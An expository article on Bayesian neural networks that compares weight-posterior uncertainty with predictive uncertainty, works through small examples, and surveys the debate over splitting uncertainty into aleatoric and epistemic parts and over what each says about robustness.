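# Weight uncertainty and predictive confidence in Bayesian neural networks, and what each says about robustness

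## From a distribution over weights to a prediction

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Ordinary training tunes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, which produces one setting of the weights and so one prediction for any input. The Bayesian version keeps many settings, gives each a probability based on how well it fits the examples and how plausible it was beforehand, and averages their predictions. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. Much of its appeal since then comes from a weakness of ordinary networks, which are often overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training examples.

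A Bayesian neural network has two uncertainties: the spread of its distribution over weights and the uncertainty of its averaged prediction for a particular input. It is natural to expect either one to indicate how well the network will perform on unfamiliar inputs. In a very simple model, the two rise and fall together as data accumulate, but this depends on a condition that neural networks violate.

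### Prior, posterior and prediction

Let $D$ stand for the training data, which consist of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its observed output, and let $w$ stand for all $d$ weights of the network together. The calculation, which Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out in full, starts from a prior and a likelihood. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over the weights before any data. Most work uses a Gaussian centred on zero, largely for its convenient mathematics; Arbel and colleagues point out that no theory favours it over the alternatives. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs under a network with weights $w$. For independent examples it is the product of the terms $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$. Bayes' rule combines the two:

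$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The left-hand side is the weight posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data. The denominator $p(D)$, known as the evidence or marginal likelihood, does not depend on $w$ and only makes the posterior integrate to one.

For a new input $x^*$ with unknown output $y^*$, the posterior predictive distribution is the average of the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

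$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_m).$$

A computer can evaluate the sum on the right, where $w_1, \dots, w_M$ are $M$ weight settings sampled from the posterior. This method is called Bayesian model averaging. It averages the networks' predictions, not their weights. If three sampled networks give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the averaged probability is 0.6.

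Ordinary training stops at a single point of the posterior. The maximum a posteriori or MAP solution is the weight setting with the highest posterior density,

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \,\bigl[\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)\bigr].$$

With a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$ on each weight, $\log p(w)$ equals $-\lVert w\rVert^2 / 2\alpha^2$ plus a constant. Maximising the sum of the log-likelihood and the log-prior is then the same as minimising the training loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. A network trained this way is therefore an approximate MAP solution, and its predictions depend only on the location of a peak of the posterior.

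### How the averaging works in practice

Neither the evidence nor the predictive integral has a closed form for a neural network, so every practical method uses a substitute for exact samples of $w$.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating motion over it. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the current state to a frictionless puck on a surface whose height is minus the log of the probability density. In each round, HMC gives the puck a random momentum, follows its path in small time steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error those steps introduce. The samples converge on the exact posterior if the simulation runs for long enough, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary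 training for one image dataset.

Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Gradient descent adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximation to the true posterior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm of this kind. The prediction is then the average of the outputs of networks sampled from the fitted distribution.

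The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered at the MAP solution $w_{\text{MAP}}$. Its covariance is $A^{-1}$, where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $w_{\text{MAP}}$, so the variance is large in directions where the posterior is flat. To make a prediction, we sample networks from this Gaussian and average their predictions.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so each pass uses a new random selection and counts as one sampled network.

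A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random initial weights. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) classes ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Izmailov and colleagues treat the members as separate peaks of the posterior. Their results give this view some support, since their ensembles' predictions were closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference's were, although none of the methods that need less computation than HMC matched it.

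### A model with one weight

A model small enough to solve on paper shows what the two uncertainties look like when they agree. Let $y = wx + \varepsilon$, where $w$ is a single weight with prior $N(0,1)$ and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that all $n$ observations lie at $x = 1$. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w)^2 \;=\; -\frac{1+n}{2}\left(w - \frac{\sum_i y_i}{1+n}\right)^2 + \text{const.}$$

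This is a Gaussian with variance $1/(1+n)$. The output at a new input is $wx^* + \varepsilon$. Multiplying $w$ by $x^*$ multiplies its variance by $x^{*2}$, and the noise adds 1, so the predictive variance is

$$\frac{x^{*2}}{1+n} + 1 .$$

| Observations $n$ | Weight variance | Predictive variance at $x^* = 1$ | Predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
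| 99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.1 |

More data shrink the weight variance, and the predictive variance falls with it at both inputs. The two terms of the formula also correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to noise in the outcome, and no amount of further data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge of the right model, and data can reduce it. In general, as Choi and colleagues write the decomposition,

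$$\mathrm{Var}[y^* \mid x^*, D] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}[y^* \mid x^*, w]\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w \mid D}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x^*, w]\bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\mathrm{Var}$ a variance, and the subscript $w \mid D$ means that the calculation runs over the weight posterior. In the one-weight model the aleatoric part is always 1 and the epistemic part is $x^{*2}/(1+n)$. (For classifiers, entropy and mutual information do a similar job.) The MAP solution has no epistemic part at all. After nine observations it gives a variance of 1 at $x^* = 10$, where the full calculation gives 11.

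Even here, the predictive variance depends on the input as well as the weight variance. With the same weight variance of 0.1, the predictive variance is 1.1 at one input and 11 at $x^* = 10$. This increase comes from the form of the model, $y = wx$, and not from any measurement of distance from the training data. There is no training data at $x^* = 0$ either, but the predictive variance there is 1, its lowest value, because every line of this form passes through the origin.

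### When a posterior should narrow

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem extends the behaviour of the one-weight model to a large class of statistical models. In the form that Choi and colleagues give, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows,

$$p(w \mid D) \;\to\; N\!\left(\hat{w}_n,\; \tfrac{1}{n}\, I(w_0)^{-1}\right).$$

Here $\hat{w}_n$ is the weight setting with the highest likelihood, $w_0$ is the true setting, and $I(w_0)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the one-weight model $I = 1$, so the theorem gives a variance of $1/n$. The exact variance is $1/(1+n)$ because the prior counts as one extra observation, which matters less as $n$ grows.

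The theorem requires that the weights be identifiable, meaning that different settings give different predictions; that the model be correct, meaning that some setting reproduces the process behind the data; and that there be enough data for a fixed number of weights. According to *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019), the posterior of a wrong model can still become Gaussian and concentrate around the weights with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A correct model is needed, however, to read Bayesian intervals as confidence intervals. Choi and colleagues agree that a wrong model does not by itself keep a posterior broad.

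A narrow posterior is therefore no evidence that the model is right. Even a model that is right on all the training inputs can have a narrow posterior and make confident but wrong predictions elsewhere. Suppose the true relation in the example above is $y = x^2 + \varepsilon$. At $x = 1$ this coincides with $y = wx + \varepsilon$ for $w = 1$, so observations there cannot distinguish the two. After 999 observations the model predicts about 10 at $x^* = 10$, with a standard deviation of 1.05. The true mean is 100, more than 80 standard deviations away.

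Neural networks do not meet the first condition. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means that every small change to the weights affects the predictions. It calls all other models strictly singular. Feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, are strictly singular, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) extends this claim to networks of virtually any architecture. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) shows that linear regression is generally identifiable, so the one-weight model meets the condition.

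Chatterjee and Sudijono also give a very small network that is on the other side:

$$f(x) = \gamma + \delta\,\frac{e^{\alpha + \beta x}}{1 + e^{\alpha + \beta x}} .$$

The network has four weights, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$. With $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and $\delta = 0$, the output is $\tfrac12$ for every input, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The likelihood is then the same for every pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, so only the prior limits how far they spread.

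The theorem's Gaussian then does not describe the posterior over the weights, even in the large-data limit. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) derives a quite different limiting shape for the posterior of singular models. Other kinds of model can have the same problem, and the choice of coordinates can cause it. *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* (2025) studies linear models of systems that change over time. It proves that the theorem cannot hold for the posterior over the standard parameters, because they are not identifiable, but does hold for a canonical set of parameters. Izmailov and colleagues argue that in large networks the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior. In the one-weight model, by contrast, nine observations reduced the variance to a tenth of its prior value.

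Singularity also affects how much averaging improves predictions. Murfet and colleagues compare the expected error of the posterior predictive distribution with that of the MAP solution, measuring error as KL divergence from the truth on inputs from the training distribution. In a regular model with $d$ weights, both errors are $d/2n$ to leading order, so averaging has no advantage with enough data. In a singular model, the error is $\lambda/n$ for the average and $C/n$ for the MAP solution, where the constants $\lambda$ and $C$ depend on the problem and $C$ is generally larger. This is a good argument for averaging, but only on inputs like the training data.

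### Senses of robustness

A robust model keeps working when something changes. Studies of Bayesian networks differ in what they change and what they count as working, so "robust" covers at least five properties.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation between input and correct output, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, blurring a photograph of a cat changes the input but not the correct label. *Accuracy under covariate shift* is the share of correct answers on inputs from the changed distribution. A common test is CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the test images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with corruptions applied at five intensities.

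Calibration is agreement between a network's confidence and how often its predictions are correct. Of all predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. *Calibration under shift* is the same agreement on shifted inputs. A network can lose accuracy and stay calibrated if its confidence falls to match.

*Detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs* means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, such as a picture of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Accuracy is meaningless on such inputs because none of the classifier's classes is correct. Detection is instead judged by how well a score, such as low confidence, separates OOD inputs from normal ones. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

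*Resistance to adversarial changes of the input* concerns an opponent who looks for the most damaging small change. Arbel and colleagues describe the typical case, in which an altered image looks the same to a person but the network now assigns it to an incorrect class.

*Resistance to changes of the weights* means that the predictions stay similar when the weights change and the input stays fixed. For example, rounding the weights to fewer digits should not change the predictions much. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), moving the weights of a small classical model away from the solution in any direction worsens the fit, whereas networks with more weights than they need have directions that don't change the function. This kind of resistance therefore depends on the direction of the change.

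A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a classifier that assigns probability 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated and remains so under any shift that keeps the classes equally common. No adversary can change its output. But its accuracy is only 10%, and its confidence can't be used to detect anything because it is the same for every input.

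A network can detect corrupted images well and still be poorly calibrated on them, because detection depends only on how the images rank by confidence. A network that is 90% confident on every clean image and 80% confident on every corrupted one separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If it classifies only 30% of the corrupted images correctly, its confidence on them is 50 percentage points too high.

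Adversarial changes are worst-case changes, unlike ordinary corruption. If a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image, a random change of a given length typically moves it only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or one fifty-fifth, as far as the worst change of that length. Good accuracy under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to adversarial changes. Sensitivity to weights also differs from sensitivity to inputs. In the one-weight model, adding $\delta$ to the weight changes the output by $\delta x$, while adding $\delta$ to the input changes it by $\delta w$. With $w = 0.01$ and $x = 100$, the output is ten thousand times more sensitive to the weight than to the input.

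Arbel and colleagues expect Bayesian networks to show more uncertainty far from the training data, and they suggest that this uncertainty could provide natural protection against adversarial inputs. More uncertainty on strange inputs would help with detection, and perhaps with calibration, but it would not make more answers correct.

Izmailov and colleagues found this split in a single network. They used HMC to sample the weights of a network for CIFAR-10, and its confidence detected OOD images at least as well as a deep ensemble's. The AUROC was 0.881 against 0.853 for pictures of house numbers, and only slightly higher, 0.857 against 0.853, for photographs of other classes of object. HMC was also the most accurate of the methods they compared on the clean test images, but it was the worst on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, where even a single conventionally trained network did better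 at high corruption intensities.

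## Measures of weight uncertainty and of predictive uncertainty

Izmailov and colleagues detected unfamiliar images using confidence from the posterior predictive distribution. This confidence has a separate value for each input, whereas measures of weight uncertainty describe the weight posterior and give one number for the whole network. Researchers can use that number to compare a network before and after more training data, but not to rank inputs by uncertainty.

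### Measures on the weights

The simplest measure of spread is the trace of the posterior covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathrm{Cov}[w \mid D]$, which adds up the variances of the $d$ individual weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}[w_j \mid D] = \mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\,\lVert w - \bar{w} \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\bar w$ is the posterior mean, so the trace is the average squared distance of a sampled weight setting from that mean. It ignores correlations between weights, and a few very uncertain weights can dominate it.

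The posterior entropy measures roughly how much volume the posterior fills:

$$H[w \mid D] = -\int p(w \mid D)\,\log_2 p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

The differential entropy of a Gaussian posterior is $\tfrac12 \log_2\bigl[(2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\bigr]$. Entropies of continuous quantities can be negative and depend on the reference measure, in effect the units (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026, *Subjective Risk Decomposition*). After 99 observations, the one-weight model has an entropy of $-1.27$ bits, which means little unless compared with another entropy in the same units.

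Two weight distributions can have the same entropy but covariance matrices with very different traces. For example, two independent Gaussian weights with variances of 1 and 0.000001 have the same entropy as two with variances of 0.001 each, because the determinants of their covariance matrices are equal. But the trace is about 500 times larger for the first pair.

The third measure is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

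$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(w \mid D)\,\Vert\,p(w)\bigr) = \int p(w \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{p(w \mid D)}{p(w)}\,dw .$$

The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior measures how much the data changed the distribution over the weights. It usually rises as the posterior narrows, so a high value tends to go with low uncertainty, but it also rises when the posterior moves away from the prior without narrowing. In the one-weight model after nine observations, it is about $1.01 + 0.72\,m^2$ bits, where $m$ is the posterior mean. The constant comes from the narrowing, and the $m^2$ term comes from the move away from zero.

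*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a common view that a learner's epistemic uncertainty is higher when its posterior over hypotheses is less concentrated. A hypothesis here is a function from inputs to predictions, and a weight setting is only one way to represent such a function. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to measuring epistemic uncertainty by the entropy of the weights. One usually cannot recover the weights from the predictions, so weight entropy can fall without a matching fall in predictive entropy. The trace and the entropy also depend on the choice of coordinates for the weights. The KL divergence from the prior does not, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

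### Measures on the prediction

Suppose that there are $K$ classes and $M$ sampled networks. Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability of class $k$ under network $m$ at the input $x^*$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average of $p_{m,k}$ over the networks. The maximum class probability, or confidence, is $\max_k \bar p_k$. The predictive entropy is

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k ,$$

which runs from 0, when one class has probability 1, to $\log_2 K$, when all classes are equally probable. For ten classes the maximum is 3.32 bits.

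With two classes, higher confidence always means lower predictive entropy, so the two measures rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order. With more classes, they can disagree. For example, an averaged prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, while (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a higher confidence of 0.6 but also a higher entropy of 1.77 bits.

Both measures use only the averaged prediction. To find out whether the individual networks agree, one splits the predictive entropy into two parts:

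$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\Vert\, \bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

This follows from writing each divergence as $\sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2 p_{m,k} - \sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2 \bar p_k$. Averaged over the networks, the first sum is minus the expected entropy, and the second, with its minus sign, is the predictive entropy, because the average of $p_{m,k}$ is $\bar p_k$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the mutual information is zero when all the networks make the same prediction and positive otherwise.

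Mutual information is symmetric, which gives an exact link to the weights. With the full posterior in place of samples, it is also the expected fall in weight entropy from learning the label at $x^*$:

$$I(y^*; w \mid x^*, D) = H[w \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y^*}\bigl[H[w \mid D, (x^*, y^*)]\bigr],$$

where $y^*$ follows the posterior predictive distribution. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit. However broad the weight posterior is, the mutual information at any input of a two-class problem is therefore at most 1, and it can be 0.

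For regression, the usual measure is the variance. If network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, the sample version of the decomposition in the previous section is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y^*] = \underbrace{\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

This follows because the average squared output is the average of $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$, and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ leaves the two terms. For example, three networks that predict means of 2, 4 and 6, each with a noise variance of 1, give an aleatoric part of 1, an epistemic part of 2.67 and a total of 3.67. The same arithmetic works for a class label coded as 0 or 1. If $p$ is a network's probability for class 1, the aleatoric part is the average of $p(1-p)$ and the epistemic part is the variance of $p$. *Label-wise Aleatoric and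 Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses these terms for each class separately.

### Computing the measures from samples

The Monte Carlo recipe for a classifier is short:

1. Draw $M$ weight settings from the weight posterior, or from whatever approximation replaces it.
2. Run the input through each of the $M$ networks and convert the logits to probabilities.
3. Average the $M$ probabilities of each class. The largest average is the maximum class probability.
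4. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities. This is the predictive entropy.
5. Compute the entropy of each network's own prediction, then average these $M$ entropies. This is the expected entropy.
6. Subtract the expected entropy from the predictive entropy to get the mutual information.

The three networks of the previous section gave the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If the only alternative is "not cat", the averaged probability of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The three networks' own entropies are 0.47, 0.72 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.55, so the mutual information, the difference between 0.97 and 0.55, is 0.42 bits.

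Small samples of networks understate disagreement. Mutual information is always zero for a single network and at most $\log_2 M$ bits for $M$ networks, or 2.32 bits for five. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each takes a lot of computation to train. Such ensembles miss unlikely regions of the posterior, which harms the estimate of epistemic uncertainty most.

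How much the members of an ensemble disagree also depends on how they are trained. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) lists batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout rate and initialisation among the settings that matter. Practitioners usually choose these settings without considering disagreement, so there is little reason to expect the members to disagree by the right amount.

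### Three two-class cases

Three simple cases show what the measures have in common and where they differ. The entropies are in bits, and the probabilities in the first column are for class 1.

| Predictions of the networks | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
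| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Heiss and colleagues compare the first two cases to a patient who consults several doctors. In one case every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and in the other each doctor is sure but their diagnoses contradict each other. Both cases give the same averaged prediction, and therefore the same confidence and predictive entropy.

Mutual information separates these two cases, but it is zero both when all the networks give 0.5 and when they all give 0.99. Expected entropy is 0.08 whenever each network is 99% confident, whether or not the networks agree. Telling all the cases apart therefore requires at least two of the three entropy measures.

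No combination of these measures shows whether the networks are right. If the true probability of class 1 is 0.5 and every network gives 0.99, the measures have the same values as in the last row. The last row also does not show how broad the weight posterior is. The sampled networks may have almost identical weights, or very different weights that give the same prediction at this input.

### Uses of the measures

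An abstaining classifier, or selective predictor, passes its most uncertain inputs to a person or declines to answer. The reason for the uncertainty matters little to that choice. When the averaged probability is 0.5, either answer has an even chance of being wrong by the model's own estimate, whether or not the networks agree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly say in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide now.

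The source of predictive uncertainty matters in active learning, where a learner with a limited budget chooses which inputs a person should label next. If all the networks give a probability of 0.5, either label fits them all equally well, so the expected information about the weights is zero. If half give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the label will strongly favour one group. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is a standard method that chooses inputs by mutual information.

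A third use is to flag inputs that may lie outside the training distribution. This use assumes that networks that agree on familiar inputs will disagree on unfamiliar ones, which the formulas do not guarantee.

### Whether the measures deserve their names

Researchers usually call expected entropy aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning, set out in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, is that fixing one hypothesis removes the uncertainty about which is right, so any remaining entropy must be noise. Since nobody knows the right hypothesis, researchers average this remaining entropy over the posterior.

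Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of these measures but reject their names. Suppose a learner has no data and regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the probability of class 1. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits (a predictive entropy of 1 bit minus an expected entropy of 0.72 bits), although one would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be at a maximum. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the belief is on probability 0 and half on probability 1, but a learner with those beliefs already knows that the label is not random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

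They also expect epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a belief shifts without changing its width. Mutual information does not meet this expectation, since it is 0.039 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 but 0.043 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85.

These values make sense if mutual information is the expected information from one label. We learn little about a coin's bias from a single toss, but if a probability is either 0 or 1, a single label is enough to tell which. The objection is a good reason not to read mutual information as a lack of knowledge, but a much weaker reason not to use it to choose inputs to label.

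The criticism of expected entropy is harder to answer, because expected entropy is the model's current estimate of the noise and so changes as the model learns. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. In three of four cases, the estimate fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data did not change. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. With a Laplace approximation, almost all of the added uncertainty was classed as epistemic, while with a deep ensemble the estimates of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose. The split between the two therefore depends on the method of inference as well as on the data.

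Finally, Wimmer and colleagues object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both have the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the labels are noisy. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the noise.

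Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to researchers using the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the entropy of the weights, the mutual information, and the amount by which predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data. People usually want to know the last of these, and mutual information is only an estimate of it.

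The learner with no data shows how poor the estimate can be. Its mutual information is 0.28 bits, which is how far unlimited data would lower its predictive entropy on average, over all the probabilities it considers possible. If the true probability of class 1 is 0.99, the entropy will fall by 0.92 bits, from 1 to 0.08, but if it is 0.5, the entropy will not fall at all. In tests on models simple enough for exact inference, Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind with little data, and the errors shrank as data accumulated.

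Choosing inputs by mutual information nevertheless works well in active learning. In the setups that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, it led to better predictions than choosing by predictive entropy, although predictive entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. Their explanation is that mutual information estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the weights. Active learning adds labels a few at a time, so the short-run quantity matters more.

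One proposal starts from a decision and its loss function. It defines uncertainty as the loss that a person expects from the best available action, given their beliefs. This gives the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. The reducible part is the expected fall in this uncertainty under a stated plan for collecting data. In this proposal, these quantities are separate from accuracy, which only a comparison with outside data can establish.

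### Whether more data would remove epistemic uncertainty

The phrase "a stated plan for collecting data" is central to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data can reduce, but Young constructs a case in which this definition contradicts the usual measure.

There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and all the training data are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1 the label equals a hidden bit $J$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the labels at input 0. A learner could therefore see a million examples at input 0 and learn nothing about $J$. The predictive entropy at input 1 stays at 1 bit, and all of it is mutual information between the label and $J$, because $J$ determines the label. A single label from input 1 would remove all of this uncertainty.

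This uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the measure but not by the definition, because further training data would not reduce it. Young resolves this by dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. In the one-weight model, observations at $x = 1$ reduced the uncertainty at $x^* = 10$ because the assumption $y = wx$ linked the two inputs, but nothing links the inputs in Young's example.

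The example is extreme, but a small amount of overlap changes it little unless the training set is large. If a fraction $\eta$ of the training inputs are at input 1 and the labels there are slightly noisy, the uncertainty eventually vanishes. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\eta$, and far fewer examples than that barely reduce the uncertainty.

An obvious defence is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this makes reducibility depend on which data one is allowed to collect, which is his own position. He adds that practice often relies on the literal definition, even if few people would defend it. Some researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data.

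Young also shows that the disagreement in an ensemble can vanish while the epistemic uncertainty remains. In a noisy version of the example, the label at input 1 matches $J$ 90% of the time and the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. An ensemble of eight small networks gave an estimate of 0.33 bits early in training and 0.0005 bits at the end. In a faithful posterior sample, half the networks would predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but training on the logarithmic loss moved every network towards the best single prediction, 0.5. This result concerns networks that learn across many versions of a problem. Young also found that in a linear model with more weights than data points, disagreement depends on the scale of the random initial weights and can be far too large or far too small.

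### Replies from defenders of the distinction

One reply is that the distinction is sound as long as one fixes the model first. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most models treat the result as random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise holds that a richer model can turn apparent noise into structure. Heiss and colleagues give the example of house sales, which look noisy when a model predicts them from price and floor area alone. Adding the location removes much of the noise.

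Alamri and colleagues offer a more formal defence, in which the disputed measures follow from the choice of a loss. Draw a network from the posterior, draw a label from that network's prediction, and charge a penalty of minus the logarithm of the label's true probability. If $p$ is the true distribution, the average penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\Vert\, p) + \text{mutual information} + \text{expected entropy}.$$

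The usual epistemic and aleatoric terms can be derived from one loss without first settling what "epistemic" and "aleatoric" should mean, and other losses produce other measures found in the literature. On this account, rival measures do not contradict each other, because they belong to different losses.

The remaining term, $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\Vert\, p)$, is the model's error. Computing it requires the true probability, so no measure of the model's own uncertainty includes it. When every network gives 0.99 and the true probability is 0.5, this term is 0.92 bits, which is almost the entire penalty, while the mutual information is zero and the expected entropy is 0.08 bits.

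Alamri and colleagues also concede that the names depend on what is deployed. Someone who plans to deploy one network, chosen at random from an ensemble, should count the disagreement as uncertainty about which network to use. For someone who deploys the average, there is no network to choose, and the same number is part of the entropy of a single prediction. They cite a firmer defence by Sale and colleagues (2026), who consider the dichotomy itself sound and blame its problems on the current mathematical frameworks. Deriving the measures from a loss answers the complaint that they are arbitrary, but not Young's objection, since nothing in the derivation implies that more training data will reduce the mutual information.

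### Matching the measure to the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, ask which measure works best for each use instead of seeking one correct measure. They derive three sets of measures from three losses. In the table, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the sampled networks, $p_k$ is one network's probability for class $k$, and $c$ is the class with the highest averaged probability.

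| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $H[\bar p]$ | $\mathbb{E}\,H[p]$ | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \bar p)$ |
| Squared (Brier) | $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | $1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k p_k^2$ | $\mathbb{E}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p_k)^2$ |
| Zero-one | $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$ | $1 - \mathbb{E}\max_k p_k$ | $\mathbb{E}[\max_k p_k - p_c]$ |

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the total uncertainty under this loss is one minus the confidence. The epistemic part is zero whenever all the networks give the highest probability to the same class. For example, if half of them give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.6, the mutual information is 0.21 bits, but the zero-one epistemic uncertainty is 0.

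Hofman and colleagues prove that a model allowed to abstain does best by answering the inputs with the lowest expected loss. Inputs should therefore be ranked by total uncertainty under the same loss used to evaluate the predictions. This means using confidence if only the number of wrong answers matters, and predictive entropy if the evaluation uses the logarithmic loss. Experiments with a random forest on forest-cover data agreed with this. The result also casts doubt on the common practice of judging epistemic measures by how well they work for abstaining.

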